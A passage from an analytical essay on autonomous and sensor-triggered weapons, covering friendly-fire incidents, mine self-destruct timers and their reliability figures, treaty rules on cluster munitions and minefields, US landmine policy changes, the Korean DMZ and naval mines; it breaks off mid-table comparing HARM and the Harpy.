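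Sofia was not the only such case. A British minister told Parliament in June 1999 that six missiles had fallen on Bulgarian territory during the conflict, and that NATO had admitted its aircraft had fired five of them by mistake (Hansard, 1999). None had injured anyone.

On 24 March 2003, the radar of an American Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. The pilot fired a HARM missile, which homed in on the radar and damaged it but caused no casualties, as US Central Command confirmed in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board said the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

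It is hard to blame the pilot for selecting the wrong target. Another Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew, and a pilot has only seconds to respond when a radar locks on to the aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot "did the right thing".

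The pilot concluded from a radar signal that the target was an enemy, and the missile homed in on the same kind of signal, so its sensor provided no independent evidence that could have exposed the mistake. A similar error occurred in the 1991 Gulf War, when a HARM damaged an American B-52 after the crew of an escorting aircraft mistook the bomber's tail-gun radar for an Iraqi radar. Checking the target against a source other than the signal, such as a reliable map of friendly batteries, might have prevented the attack near Najaf.

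### When people match the profile

A tank remains a military object from one day to the next, but a person can become a lawful target or stop being one within seconds, often without any change that a simple sensor could measure.

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their reasons. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A camera would record the same movements in both cases, and a pressure plate would register the same weight.

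States do not agree on a signal for surrender. Some treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle moves much like one preparing to fire it. The wounded are also protected, but no single behaviour identifies them, since they may lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave their arms in pain. A tripwire responds in the same way to anyone who pulls it, including people who are wounded or trying to surrender.

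Keeping civilians out solves only part of the problem. An army that fences off a minefield and patrols the fence can be fairly confident that anyone who steps on a mine there is a soldier, but it still can't know whether the soldier is attacking, wounded or trying to surrender.

Defenders of such weapons can reply that artillery crews don't know this either, since they shell trenches they can't see, where some of the men may already be wounded. The law doesn't condemn every such attack, because it protects soldiers whom the attacker recognizes, or should recognize in the circumstances, as out of the fight. But an artillery crew acts on recent information and can stop when an observer reports a surrender, while engineers who have left a minefield won't get such a report in time. The ICRC argues that using anti-personnel weapons that can't recognize surrender or injury may, in some circumstances,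 amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors. It considers the danger greatest when armies use these weapons in swarms or otherwise at scale.

There is also a moral objection, which would remain even if the sensors improved. Article 36 argues that a weapon that uses sensors to target people reduces them to data points, then kills or injures them because their data match its target. The objection can't rest only on the machine's lack of understanding, since a rifle bullet doesn't recognize its victim as a person either. But somebody aimed the rifle at that victim, while nobody has made any judgement about the person who steps on a mine.

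For these reasons the ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It says armies now use autonomous weapons against objects, not people. That claim is too simple, because the ICRC also counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, and anti-personnel mines have maimed people for generations. Saxon also writes that South Korea and Israel have placed weapons on their borders that can detect approaching people and respond with lethal force, although accounts differ on whether an operator must approve each shot.

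### The Claymore's two triggers

A weapon doesn't need a target profile if a person decides when it explodes. The Claymore, an American anti-personnel mine, shows how much difference this makes, because soldiers can rig it to explode either on a person's command or without one. Its curved plastic case, about the size of a large book, holds explosive packed behind some 700 steel balls. When it explodes, the balls spray out in a fan that is deadly to about 50 metres.

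When the mine is command-detonated, a soldier watches the ground in front of it and fires it by squeezing a hand-held device connected to it by wire. The soldier can hold fire if a child walks into view or enemy troops appear with their hands up. When the mine is victim-activated, the soldier runs a tripwire across the path and leaves, and anyone who pulls the wire sets off the mine.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) say the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the environment triggers them, not the user. By that test, a Claymore mine goes from user-triggered to environment-triggered when somebody attaches a tripwire. The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, makes the same distinction by covering mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

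Command detonation doesn't guarantee a good decision. A frightened soldier who fires at a noise in the dark distinguishes targets hardly better than a tripwire does. But the soldier can wait for a better look, call out, or be told over the radio that a friendly patrol is coming back. Command detonation requires someone to stay within sight of the mine, and avoiding this is one of the main reasons armies use tripwires.

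### Five conditions for sensor-fuzed weapons

Sensor-fuzed weapons are harder to classify. The ICRC lists them among existing autonomous weapons, while Work counts the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because its aircrew selects the group of vehicles to attack. The states that negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions wrote technical conditions and avoided the question.

Their treaty bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, which can hit a wide area at once and leave duds that kill people for years afterwards. A munition falls outside the ban, however, if it meets all five of the following conditions:

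- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The limit on the number of submunitions restricts how many separate explosions one shell or bomb can cause. The minimum weight rules out the small bomblets that older cluster weapons scattered by the hundred. A submunition that finds no target should blow itself up, and if that fails, the self-deactivating feature should leave it inert.

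Only the treaty's condition about a single target object concerns what the sensor accepts. It doesn't require the object to be military or set a maximum error rate. A submunition that detected and destroyed individual buses would meet the condition, although the general law of armed conflict would still forbid the attack.

The numerical conditions are much stricter. SMArt 155, which carries two heavy submunitions, meets them, and so does BONUS, a similar French and Swedish shell. The CBU-105 fails because it carries 40 skeets, each weighing less than four kilograms. Counting the ten canisters that hold the skeets as the submunitions wouldn't help, because the limit is fewer than ten.

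Humanitarian groups had good reason to distrust exemptions based on technical features. Israel fired M85 bomblets with self-destruct fuzes into Lebanon in 2006, and supporters had claimed a failure rate of around 1 per cent or less. Norwegian People's Aid and its partners estimated in a 2007 study that the rate on the ground was nearer 10 per cent. Soft soil, poor storage and awkward angles of impact can cause a mechanism that works on a test range to fail. Critics also feared that commanders who trusted the mechanism would fire closer to villages.

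Supporters of the exemption could reply that the treaty requires both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a separate means of deactivation, whereas the M85's self-destruct fuze wasn't electronic. The treaty also caps the number of submunitions in each weapon, which limits the damage if these mechanisms fail. An American M26 rocket carries 644 bomblets, so a 10 per cent failure rate would leave about 64 duds. At the same rate, a hundred SMArt 155 shells would leave about 20, before allowing for self-deactivation.

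A submunition's safety mechanisms reduce the danger from duds but do little to prevent mistaken targeting. They could all work perfectly and the submunition could still select and destroy a bus. Ukrainian gunners have fired both SMArt 155 and BONUS at Russian armour, but published footage of successful hits can't show how often the sensors chose something else. Until armies release such figures, the best way to protect a bus is for the crew to check the road before firing.

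## Limits on how long a weapon stays active

Checking a road protects a bus only while the check is accurate, but a mine can stay live for years after that. Armies can limit how long a weapon stays live by using one that deactivates itself. Governments first required this for weapons used at sea, more than a century ago.

### The one-hour rule

In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague agreed on a convention on submarine contact mines, whose text the U.S. State Department has published. They acknowledged in the preamble that they could not ban these mines, so they tried to make them less dangerous to peaceful shipping. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour of leaving its user's control. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo had to become harmless once it missed its target.

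These rules require a weapon to be disabled at about the point where its user's choices no longer limit what it can hit. A drifting mine, for example, goes wherever the current takes it. The original Harpoon's design followed the same principle, since the missile destroyed itself after an unsuccessful search.

The convention was much less strict about anchored mines that stayed where they were laid. Governments promised only to "do their utmost" to make these harmless within a limited time, which the convention did not specify. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to warn shipping as soon as military needs allowed. Countries whose mines didn't meet the standards had only to convert them "as soon as possible". The rules applied only if every country in the war had joined the convention.

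Partly for that last reason, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, according to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*. It also covers only contact mines, not magnetic or acoustic ones. The article still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

### How a mine switches itself off

Scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the ground, are the land weapons that most need a time limit. The American Gator system is a bomb that opens in the air and releases both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. In 1991 the US Air Force's version held 72 BLU-91 anti-tank mines and 22 BLU-92 anti-personnel mines.

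*Military Operations* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, quotes an Army field manual on how the mines work after release. Each mine needs two arming signals at release. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct timer. A short delay lets the mine come to rest and the aircraft get away. The mine then tests its own circuits, and about 0.5 per cent fail the test and blow up immediately. The others stay live until something sets them off or the timer runs out.

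Most American mine systems have timer settings of 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days. The timer can fire at any point in the last fifth of the set period, so mines with a 4-hour setting start exploding after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and those with a 15-day setting after 12 days.

A mine of this kind needs power to detonate, so if the timer fails, the mine should still stop working when its battery runs down, which takes up to 120 days. This self-deactivation should be reliable because it does not depend on a mechanism working at the right moment. But the mine stays on the ground with its explosive inside, and it looks the same as a live one.

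### The numbers in Amended Protocol II

Governments made these features a legal requirement in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, usually called Amended Protocol II, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. For anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the back-up included, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

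Out of 10,000 activated mines, the protocol allows 1,000 to remain after a month and ten to still work after four months. If the timers only just meet the protocol's standard, the batteries have to disable at least 99 per cent of the remaining 1,000. The protocol sets no limit for the three months in between, so up to a tenth of the mines could lawfully stay live for much of that time.

Both limits concern how manufacturers design and build the mines. The protocol doesn't prescribe a test or require anyone to go back to a battlefield and count failures. The limits cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that never armed doesn't count as a failure, although it may be lying in someone's field.

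Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless the army fences off and watches the minefield. A narrower exception lets soldiers use directional mines like the Claymore without a fence for up to 72 hours if the mines are right beside their unit and the soldiers keep civilians away.

The protocol sets a weak standard for air-dropped anti-vehicle mines, which can destroy a bus. It requires self-destruction or self-neutralization (a mechanism that makes the mine inoperable without necessarily exploding it) only "to the extent feasible", with no time limit in days and no maximum failure rate. The back-up mechanism has to disable the mine once it no longer serves its military purpose, but the army that laid the mine judges when that is.

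### Claimed and observed reliability

The Pentagon has claimed far better results than the protocol requires. It told GAO that 99.99 per cent of its mines self-destruct and that self-deactivation works more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Its programme office said testers had used almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years and had no live ones left at the end. In a 2020 statement, Vic Mercado, a senior Pentagon policy official, put the chance of an American mine being active after its set period at "6 in 1 million", but didn't explain where the number came from.

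Tests on 67,000 mines can't establish a failure rate as low as 6 in a million. When testers find no failures among *n* mines, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 67,000 mines that is 45 in a million. Showing 6 in a million would take about 500,000 mines without a failure. The Pentagon might have multiplied the failure rates of the timer and its back-up, the battery, but the rates it gave GAO multiply to one in a billion. Multiplying also assumes that whatever breaks the timer doesn't affect the battery.

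A mine's timer, like the M85's fuzes in Lebanon, may work less well on a battlefield than at a proving ground. Army manuals warn that self-destruct mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges.

The 1991 Gulf War provided some evidence of how the mines perform in combat. American forces reported using 117,634, all of them scatterable and nearly all Gators. At the failure rate the Pentagon claimed, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. After the war, Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. CMS reported finding 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines.

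There are good reasons to take CMS's count seriously. The company employed more than 500 trained people, about 150 of them retired from the US military's bomb-disposal service. Kuwait paid by the area cleared, so CMS gained nothing by exaggerating the number of mines. The Pentagon's own project manager for mines visited, saw unexploded American ordnance, and judged the company's recording thorough and accurate.

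The count still has a serious flaw. CMS listed 746 RAAM mines, which are delivered by artillery, but American forces reported firing only 432 in the entire war. Either the clearance teams misidentified some of the mines or the forces' records are incomplete. The Department of Defense said a draft of GAO's report contained factual inaccuracies and disputed the contractor's data, but it gave GAO no alternative count.

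Leaving out the artillery mines removes that problem. CMS found 1,046 Gator mines, about 0.9 per cent of those reportedly dropped by American aircraft. The proportion was 3 per cent for the anti-personnel type and 0.2 per cent for the anti-tank type. If the records of use are right, these are minimum rates, because many Gators fell in Iraq or other parts of Kuwait, and GAO received no counts from those areas.

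| Figure | Mines per 10,000 | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol limit at 30 days | 1,000 not self-destructed | Treaty design standard |
| Protocol limit at 120 days | 10 still working | Treaty design standard |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 200 to 500 not self-destructed as intended | No basis given |
| Pentagon's figure to GAO | 1 not self-destructed | Almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground |
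| Gators in Kuwait | At least 90 found unexploded | One sector's count, divided by all Gators used |
| Pentagon's figure in 2020 | 0.06 still active | No basis given |

*The rate for Kuwait is a calculation from the counts in GAO's report.*

The figures in the Army's manual for its soldiers were much closer to what CMS found than those the Pentagon gave to Congress's auditors and the public. The Gator's anti-personnel mines could have failed 300 times as often as the Pentagon claimed and still easily met the protocol's 30-day limit.

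But the figures measure different things. A mine that never armed can't self-destruct, but it isn't active either. In Gator tests, about 3 per cent of the anti-tank mines that survived landing failed to arm, as did 5 per cent of the anti-personnel ones. At those rates, roughly 4,000 mines would have failed to arm in the Gulf War, more than enough to account for every Gator that CMS found. Later tests of Volcano, another American scatterable system, fit this explanation. The failures in a batch of 564 mines included 24 that hadn't armed and only one hazardous dud.

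So the Pentagon could be right that very few mines remain active and still mislead civilians about how many remain on the ground. CMS's staff treated the mines they found as hazardous, and some said they had seen what they believed were Gators explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. If they identified the mines correctly, the explosive remained dangerous long after the batteries should have died.

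Timers did not reassure American commanders either. According to a joint report after the war, they were afraid to use mines, including scatterable ones, because the mines might kill their own troops. GAO found no American casualties that the services attributed to American mines, but nobody identified the type of mine that hurt or killed 46 of the 81 mine casualties. GAO also received no evidence that the 117,634 mines had harmed or delayed any Iraqi forces.

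### Gator mines near Shiraz

On 26 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published pictures of metal objects from the southern outskirts of Shiraz. It described them as packages resembling canned food, "somewhat larger than tuna cans", as quoted in The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers*. Three weapons experts told Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images and data, that the objects appeared to be BLU-91/B anti-tank mines from the Gator system. Four experts consulted by the Washington Post agreed, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

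Bellingcat matched some of the footage to Kafari, a village near Shiraz. At least three mines lay about two kilometres from the entrance to a reported underground missile base. Another image, analysed in the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), a database in which specialists identify weapons from photographs, shows a square adaptor on the mine. Vehicles can also scatter BLU-91/Bs, but the adaptor indicated that this one came from an air-dropped bomb.

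The United States is the only country in the war known to have Gator mines. According to 45eNord.ca's *Les États-Unis lâchent-ils des mines pour arrêter les lanceurs de missiles iraniens ?* (2026), Bellingcat found no record of their transfer to Israel, and American companies developed them after the United States had stopped arming Iran. Laying mines around the base would also have a plausible military purpose, since they could destroy missile launchers moving in or out and make it harder to bring up heavy equipment to reopen entrances that bombing had blocked.

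Reports of the number of deaths vary. Iran's state news agency said at least one person had died, Bellingcat cited local reports of at least two, and other Iranian media said several. Common Dreams describes a 31-year-old father who died when he picked up a mine. Large vehicles normally set off a BLU-91/B, but picking one up could too. In one Gator test that GAO describes, an anti-tank mine didn't explode when testers triggered it, but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

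US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment when CBS News asked whether it had used the mines. It later released a photograph of an F-16 carrying bomb casings that could hold Gators, but according to the Open Source Munitions Portal, several other cluster weapons use the same family of casings. The United States has not admitted using the mines, and no public evidence traces one to a particular aircraft. The Iranians could in principle have made copies and placed them in the village, though 45eNord.ca considers it unlikely that they had access to real ones. The photographs, the adaptor and the lack of any other known owner make American use very probable. Landmine Monitor, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, more cautiously concludes that American forces "may have used" the mines in or near populated areas.

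Nobody outside the force that dropped the mines knows their timer setting. Mines set for 4 hours should have destroyed themselves by the morning after an overnight drop, so the mines people were still finding and filming had probably been set for 48 hours or 15 days, unless they had failed to self-destruct. It is unclear whether anti-personnel mines fell on the village. The Gator bombs of 1991 carried both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, but Amael Kotlarski of Janes, a defence intelligence company, saw no anti-personnel mines in the images and cautioned that people might not have found them yet.

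### While the timer is running

If the mines at Kafari worked as designed, the village should be much safer by the summer than it would have been with mines that never expire. But the timer could not protect the man who picked one up in March. Until its timer runs out, a mine is set off by the same things as a mine without one, so it is just as dangerous to a bus that crosses it in the third hour.

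A short setting also helps because the commander's information has less time to become outdated. An officer who has watched a road all evening may have good reason to think that only military vehicles will use it in the next four hours. Over 15 days, families flee or return, farmers go back to their fields, and the front may move. The officer would need to predict all of this on the day the aircraft takes off.

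The timer also creates a danger. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned in CBS News that a Gator mine "could just spontaneously detonate" beside somebody who didn't know it was there. With the 15-day setting, each mine can go off at any time in the last three days. A family that went out after 12 days indoors would be among the mines just as they began to explode. Bomb-disposal teams avoid these explosions by leaving Gators alone for 22 days, which is the longest setting plus a safety margin of about half. Villagers who need to fetch water or feed animals often can't wait that long, and they may not know about the timer.

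A mine that went dead without exploding would spare bystanders the final blast, but people couldn't tell it from a live one, so they would have to avoid the land until somebody removed it. Self-destruction clears most of the ground but exposes people nearby to explosions for a few hours or days. It is usually the better option if everybody nearby knows when the explosions will happen. The protocol requires armies to give effective advance warning of air-dropped mines that may affect civilians, unless "circumstances do not permit". An army that hopes to surprise a missile crew will be tempted to rely on that exception.

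Time limits can also lead an army to use more mines, so the failure rate for a single mine understates how many a long campaign leaves behind. To block a road for three months with 15-day mines, an army would have to lay them at least six times. If each laying used 1,000 mines and 3 per cent failed to explode, 180 would be left on the ground. That is still far better than 1,000 permanent mines, especially since most of the 180 would have dead batteries or would never have armed.

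### What the casualty figures count

Timers are meant to prevent a very large harm. Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* lists 1,955 people killed, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown. The National reports that the total rose 10 per cent from 2024.

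The researchers could establish the status of about 6,050 of the 6,929 casualties. Of these, 5,078 (84 per cent) were recorded as civilians, but the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) applies that percentage to all 6,929. Half of the civilians whose age group was known were children.

The count of 6,929 casualties combines those from mines, including improvised ones, with those from explosive remnants of war, such as shells, grenades and cluster bomblets that failed to go off. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) is therefore wrong to attribute them all to anti-personnel mines. A rule about mine timers would not have protected a child who picked up an old grenade, and the published totals don't show how many such cases there were.

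In Syria, which had the second-most casualties, the number rose by more than half to 1,602 as people went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Many of them must have encountered explosives that soldiers had left months or years earlier, and self-destructing mines would have prevented some of those injuries. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, and both the army and its opponents are still laying mines there. Timers would help in Myanmar too, but some victims would have reached a newly laid mine before it expired. Working out how many would require knowing when each mine was laid, and investigators rarely have that information.

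### American policy since 2020

US administrations have disagreed about whether a timer is enough to make a mine acceptable. According to the Stimson Center, President Obama's policy confined the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. In January 2020 the Trump administration replaced it with the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), which removed the geographic limit and relied on the timer instead.

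The 2020 policy prohibited the use of "persistent" mines, meaning mines that did not have both self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Every activated mine had to be designed to destroy itself within 30 days, and some within two hours or 48 hours. These requirements went further than Amended Protocol II because they also covered anti-vehicle mines and all mines that soldiers lay by hand. But the policy set no maximum failure rate of its own.

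In the question-and-answer sheet with Mercado's statement, the Pentagon argued that it no longer needed to distinguish between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, since all the mines in its operational inventory had these safety features. That makes sense for the years after a battle, when both kinds should be inert, but much less for the first few days, when an anti-personnel mine can kill anyone who walks past and an anti-vehicle mine usually needs a vehicle to set it off.

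President Biden restored the Korean limit in June 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, his administration also said it would not develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, and promised to destroy stocks not needed to defend South Korea. In late 2024, however, it announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine under what it called a limited exception (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

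On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew the department's rules for carrying out Biden's policy. His memorandum lifted the geographic limits again and let regional commanders authorize mines, according to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. It kept the ban on mines without timers. In the attached interim policy, the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, "will continue its commitment not to employ persistent landmines". The 30-day maximum and the battery back-up also remain.

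The ban on persistent mines may not last, because the interim policy applies only until Hegseth signs a new one, which he told officials to recommend within 90 days. He listed five things he expected the new policy to contain, including the absence of geographic limits, but did not list a ban on persistent mines. He did write that the policy should limit the risk to non-combatants and comply with international law. That law would still allow some mines without timers, such as anti-personnel mines inside a guarded fence.

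Under the 2020 policy, the department was also supposed to keep dismantling the persistent mines in its inactive stockpiles. The 2025 policy allows it to dismantle only inoperable or unsafe mines, so it will retain working mines that its own rules forbid it to use in combat.

Biden's 2022 policy restricted only anti-personnel mines, so anti-tank mines at Kafari would have been permitted without the December change. If the bombs carried a mix of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, as in 1991, using the anti-personnel mines in Iran would have broken the 2022 policy but not its replacement.

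Both the 2020 and 2025 policies also allow the services to buy systems that an operator can switch on when a threat is near and off when it has passed. Unlike a timer, such a switch could protect people during the active period, but only if somebody is watching the ground and the signal reaches the mine.

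## Limits on where a weapon can act

An army that can't switch off its mines can still control who gets near them. A pressure plate responds to a child as it does to a soldier, but this matters far less where children can't enter. Scharre and Horowitz argue that people keep some control over a mine because it stays where they put it, so they know where it will explode even if they don't know who will set it off. In a footnote, they add that this control also depends on accurate records and on holding the ground.

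### Recording, marking and fencing

For mines laid by hand, Amended Protocol II requires those records to fix the minefield's position from at least two reference points and show its perimeter. The records must also list the number and type of mines, their fuses and working life, when the mines were laid, and any anti-handling devices. Where feasible, the records must show the position of every mine, although for mines laid in rows the position of each row is enough. The army must keep copies at a headquarters senior enough to protect them.

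The protocol also requires each warning sign to be a red or orange triangle or square with a yellow reflecting border. A triangle must measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres. Each sign should carry a danger symbol and the word "mines" in both the local language and an international one. The signs must be close enough together for a civilian approaching from any side to see one.

The strictest duties apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines without the timers and back-ups described earlier. The army must mark the perimeter, put up a fence or other barrier, and have soldiers monitor the area, "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians", so a fence that villagers regularly climb through would not be enough. The army must also try to stop people from taking or defacing the fence and signs, and must clear the mines before it leaves. The Ottawa Convention, as reprinted by the National Academies,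 requires the same kind of marking, monitoring and fencing until a country has destroyed the banned mines.

Anti-vehicle mines are exempt from the fencing rule. The protocol requires "all feasible precautions" for them and lists fences, signs, warnings and monitoring only as examples. Feasibility depends partly on military considerations, and an army may well object that a sign would also warn enemy drivers. So the engineers in the first section who mined a road must record their mines and consider a fence, but they could lawfully leave without building one.

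A marked minefield can still be useful to an army because enemy vehicles have to stop or go round it. The protocol also covers "phoney minefields", which contain no mines and work only if people believe the signs.

### When the army leaves

These protections are easiest to keep up while the front stays still. If an enemy attack drives the army out, Amended Protocol II suspends its duties to fence, monitor and clear the mined area until it can carry them out again. The force that takes the ground must protect civilians from the mines "to the maximum extent feasible".

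That force may not know where the mines are. The protocol requires the two sides to exchange records only after active hostilities end. Even then, if either side's troops are still on the other's territory, both may withhold records for security reasons until the troops leave. If the war ends in a long occupation, the records could be withheld for years. Meanwhile, whoever controls the land must clear the mines. The army that laid them must provide technical and material help, but only to the extent that the new controller allows.

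The protocol has no remedy for records that are lost or wrong. When a clearance team can't trust the records, as may have been the case in Kuwait, it has to treat much more land as dangerous than the mines cover.

It is even harder to keep people away from mines scattered from the air. The army must record the estimated area, usually by the coordinates of its corners, along with the number of mines and their timer settings. It must mark the area on the ground only "when feasible", and it doesn't have to fence or guard it. Aircraft usually drop these mines on enemy-held land, where the attacker has nobody to put up a fence. The rules rely on timers and advance warnings instead. At Kafari, a perfect record in an American headquarters wouldn't have kept anyone off the mines that week, though it would have helped clearance teams later.

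### The Korean border

The border between North and South Korea is the best-known example of a mined area that is closed and guarded. The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about four kilometres wide, has separated the two armies since the armistice of 1953. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that signed the armistice, has jurisdiction over the southern half. South of the DMZ is the Civilian Control Zone, where the South Korean army restricts entry. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2020* lists 828,000 mines at 1,308 sites in South Korea, including 380,000 in the DMZ and 389,000 in the Civilian Control Zone.

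Supporters of these mines argue that they could delay an invasion and that hardly any civilians can reach those in the DMZ. Anyone who crosses it in wartime is very likely to be a soldier, so a crude pressure plate does less harm there than on a village path. Presidents Obama and Biden accepted some version of this argument when they made Korea the exception to their limits on anti-personnel mines.

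But the Korean DMZ has mostly been at peace since 1953. With no invaders to step on the mines, almost everyone they injure, however few, is someone the army didn't mean to hurt. Even soldiers who cross are not all attackers, since a few North Koreans have defected through the DMZ on foot. Supporters say the mines deter invasion, a benefit that would not show up in casualty figures.

A second objection is that many of the mines are outside the DMZ. Farmers work in parts of the Civilian Control Zone, and another 9,000 mines lie at 67 sites in rear areas. The counts are also unreliable. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2017* (2017), South Korea reported in 2006 that there were about 970,000 mines in the southern DMZ and only 30,000 in the Civilian Control Zone. The later figure for the Civilian Control Zone is 13 times higher. The last extensive mine-laying was in 1988,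 so new mines probably don't explain the increase. A recount or a change in how officials drew the zones seems more plausible, but either would mean that records have been poor even at one of the world's most closely guarded borders.

Nautilus Institute's *Landmines* reports a 2015 estimate by Peace Sharing, a South Korean group, that mines had killed 158 civilians and injured 304. It also notes that the government had never officially surveyed civilian victims. The estimate doesn't show how many of the victims were inside a restricted area, so it can't measure how well the fences work.

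Fences also do little to keep mines inside a minefield. North Korea uses anti-personnel mines in small pine boxes, and monsoon floods have carried some of them south. Asia Business Daily's *Landmines Still Buried Across the Country* reports that these mines have injured civilians and that one turned up on an island near Incheon in 2017. South Korean engineers have no record of where these mines came from, and more may wash south. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) cites reports that North Korea laid new mines in the DMZ in 2023 and 2024.

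The arrangement is also very hard to end. South Korea destroyed 767 anti-personnel mines in 2023, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2024* (2024). At that rate, removing them all would take more than a thousand years, although the army presumably means to keep many of them. Somebody has to guard the area until the mines are gone. Few countries have a border that soldiers could guard for 70 years, so Korea is weak evidence that an army could safely leave permanent mines elsewhere.

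### Danger areas at sea

Navies cannot fence off the open sea, so they declare danger areas and rely on ships to avoid them. Under the 1907 Hague convention, a navy that stops watching its mines must notify shipowners, and must also notify governments through diplomatic channels. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), which summarizes a workshop of legal experts, describes further rules. Countries at war may not mine a neutral country's territorial waters. If they mine international waters, they must have due regard for neutral shipping, which may mean providing a safe alternative route.

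A navy has to give notice of a minefield only once military needs allow, so keeping a new one secret for a time doesn't automatically break the law. Even a prompt notice works only if it reaches every ship. The *Jagvivek* sailed into a missile range because it hadn't received notice of the range.

The United States holds that it may lay armed mines in international waters before a war begins if self-defence requires it, but accepts that it must then keep a presence on the scene to warn approaching ships. This presence is closer to the guarded fence of the DMZ than to a printed notice, and it is correspondingly expensive.

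Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, calls these rules among the most underdeveloped in the law of armed conflict. He finds strong grounds to believe that Ukraine complies with them in practice, although it is uncertain whether the convention binds Ukraine.

The Captor mine, which released a torpedo at passing submarines, shows how much the choice of location matters. Aircraft or submarines laid Captors in lines across deep water to form a barrier. According to Military Periscope, an anchor dropped to the seabed while the torpedo's capsule floated upright above it at a preset depth. The mine's passive sonar gave off no sound that might reveal it, and compared the sounds it picked up with a library of acoustic signatures. *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page from the association of the US Navy patrol squadron VP-4, explains that the torpedo then followed the submarine's noise until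 it hit the hull.

An ordinary mine endangers only vessels that come very close. If a Captor's torpedo could chase a submarine for seven kilometres, a single mine would endanger any matching submarine in an area of about 150 square kilometres. Because of this reach, Scharre and Horowitz consider mines that release torpedoes arguably more like loitering munitions than traditional mines. But the Captor's capsule stayed anchored, so the navy could mark the danger area on a chart. The capsule was also deep enough that the navy needed no guards to keep most other traffic away.

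The 1907 convention doesn't cover Captor, although customary law does. Chatham House suggests that a mine that can discriminate between targets needn't become inactive if it breaks loose, because its users should have programmed it to attack only lawful ones. This would remove the limit on location and rely entirely on the sensor. A drifting mine could end up among neutral submarines whose sounds nobody had checked against its library.

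### A missile with a search box

Before launch, crews can program some missiles, such as Britain's Brimstone, with the coordinates of a box's corners. The missile is meant to attack only inside that box. It flies there, and its seeker looks for objects that fit the target profile. If the seeker finds none, the missile should destroy itself.

The crew has to choose the size of the box. A small box may be empty when the missile arrives, because tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour cover five kilometres in ten minutes. Doubling each side makes the tanks more likely to still be inside, but it quadruples the area and the expected number of other vehicles in it. The box is also only as accurate as the missile's navigation. If jamming shifts the missile's estimate of its position by 500 metres, the box shifts by the same distance, perhaps onto a village that the crew had excluded.

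A missile that can attack only inside a box drawn by its crew may be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether the crew has selected a target. If the crew has seen a column of tanks and draws the box around it, they have selected a specific group, and the missile can count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. If they draw the same box around a crossroads because tanks often pass there, nobody has selected a target, and the missile would be working as an autonomous weapon even though its seeker and settings are the same.

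### The Harpy and the homing missile

The Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar, searches a much larger area. A crew launches it from a vehicle behind the front. It flies to the search area, circles while listening for radar transmissions, and dives into a radar that fits its profile. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, the American missile that also homes in on radar:

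| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
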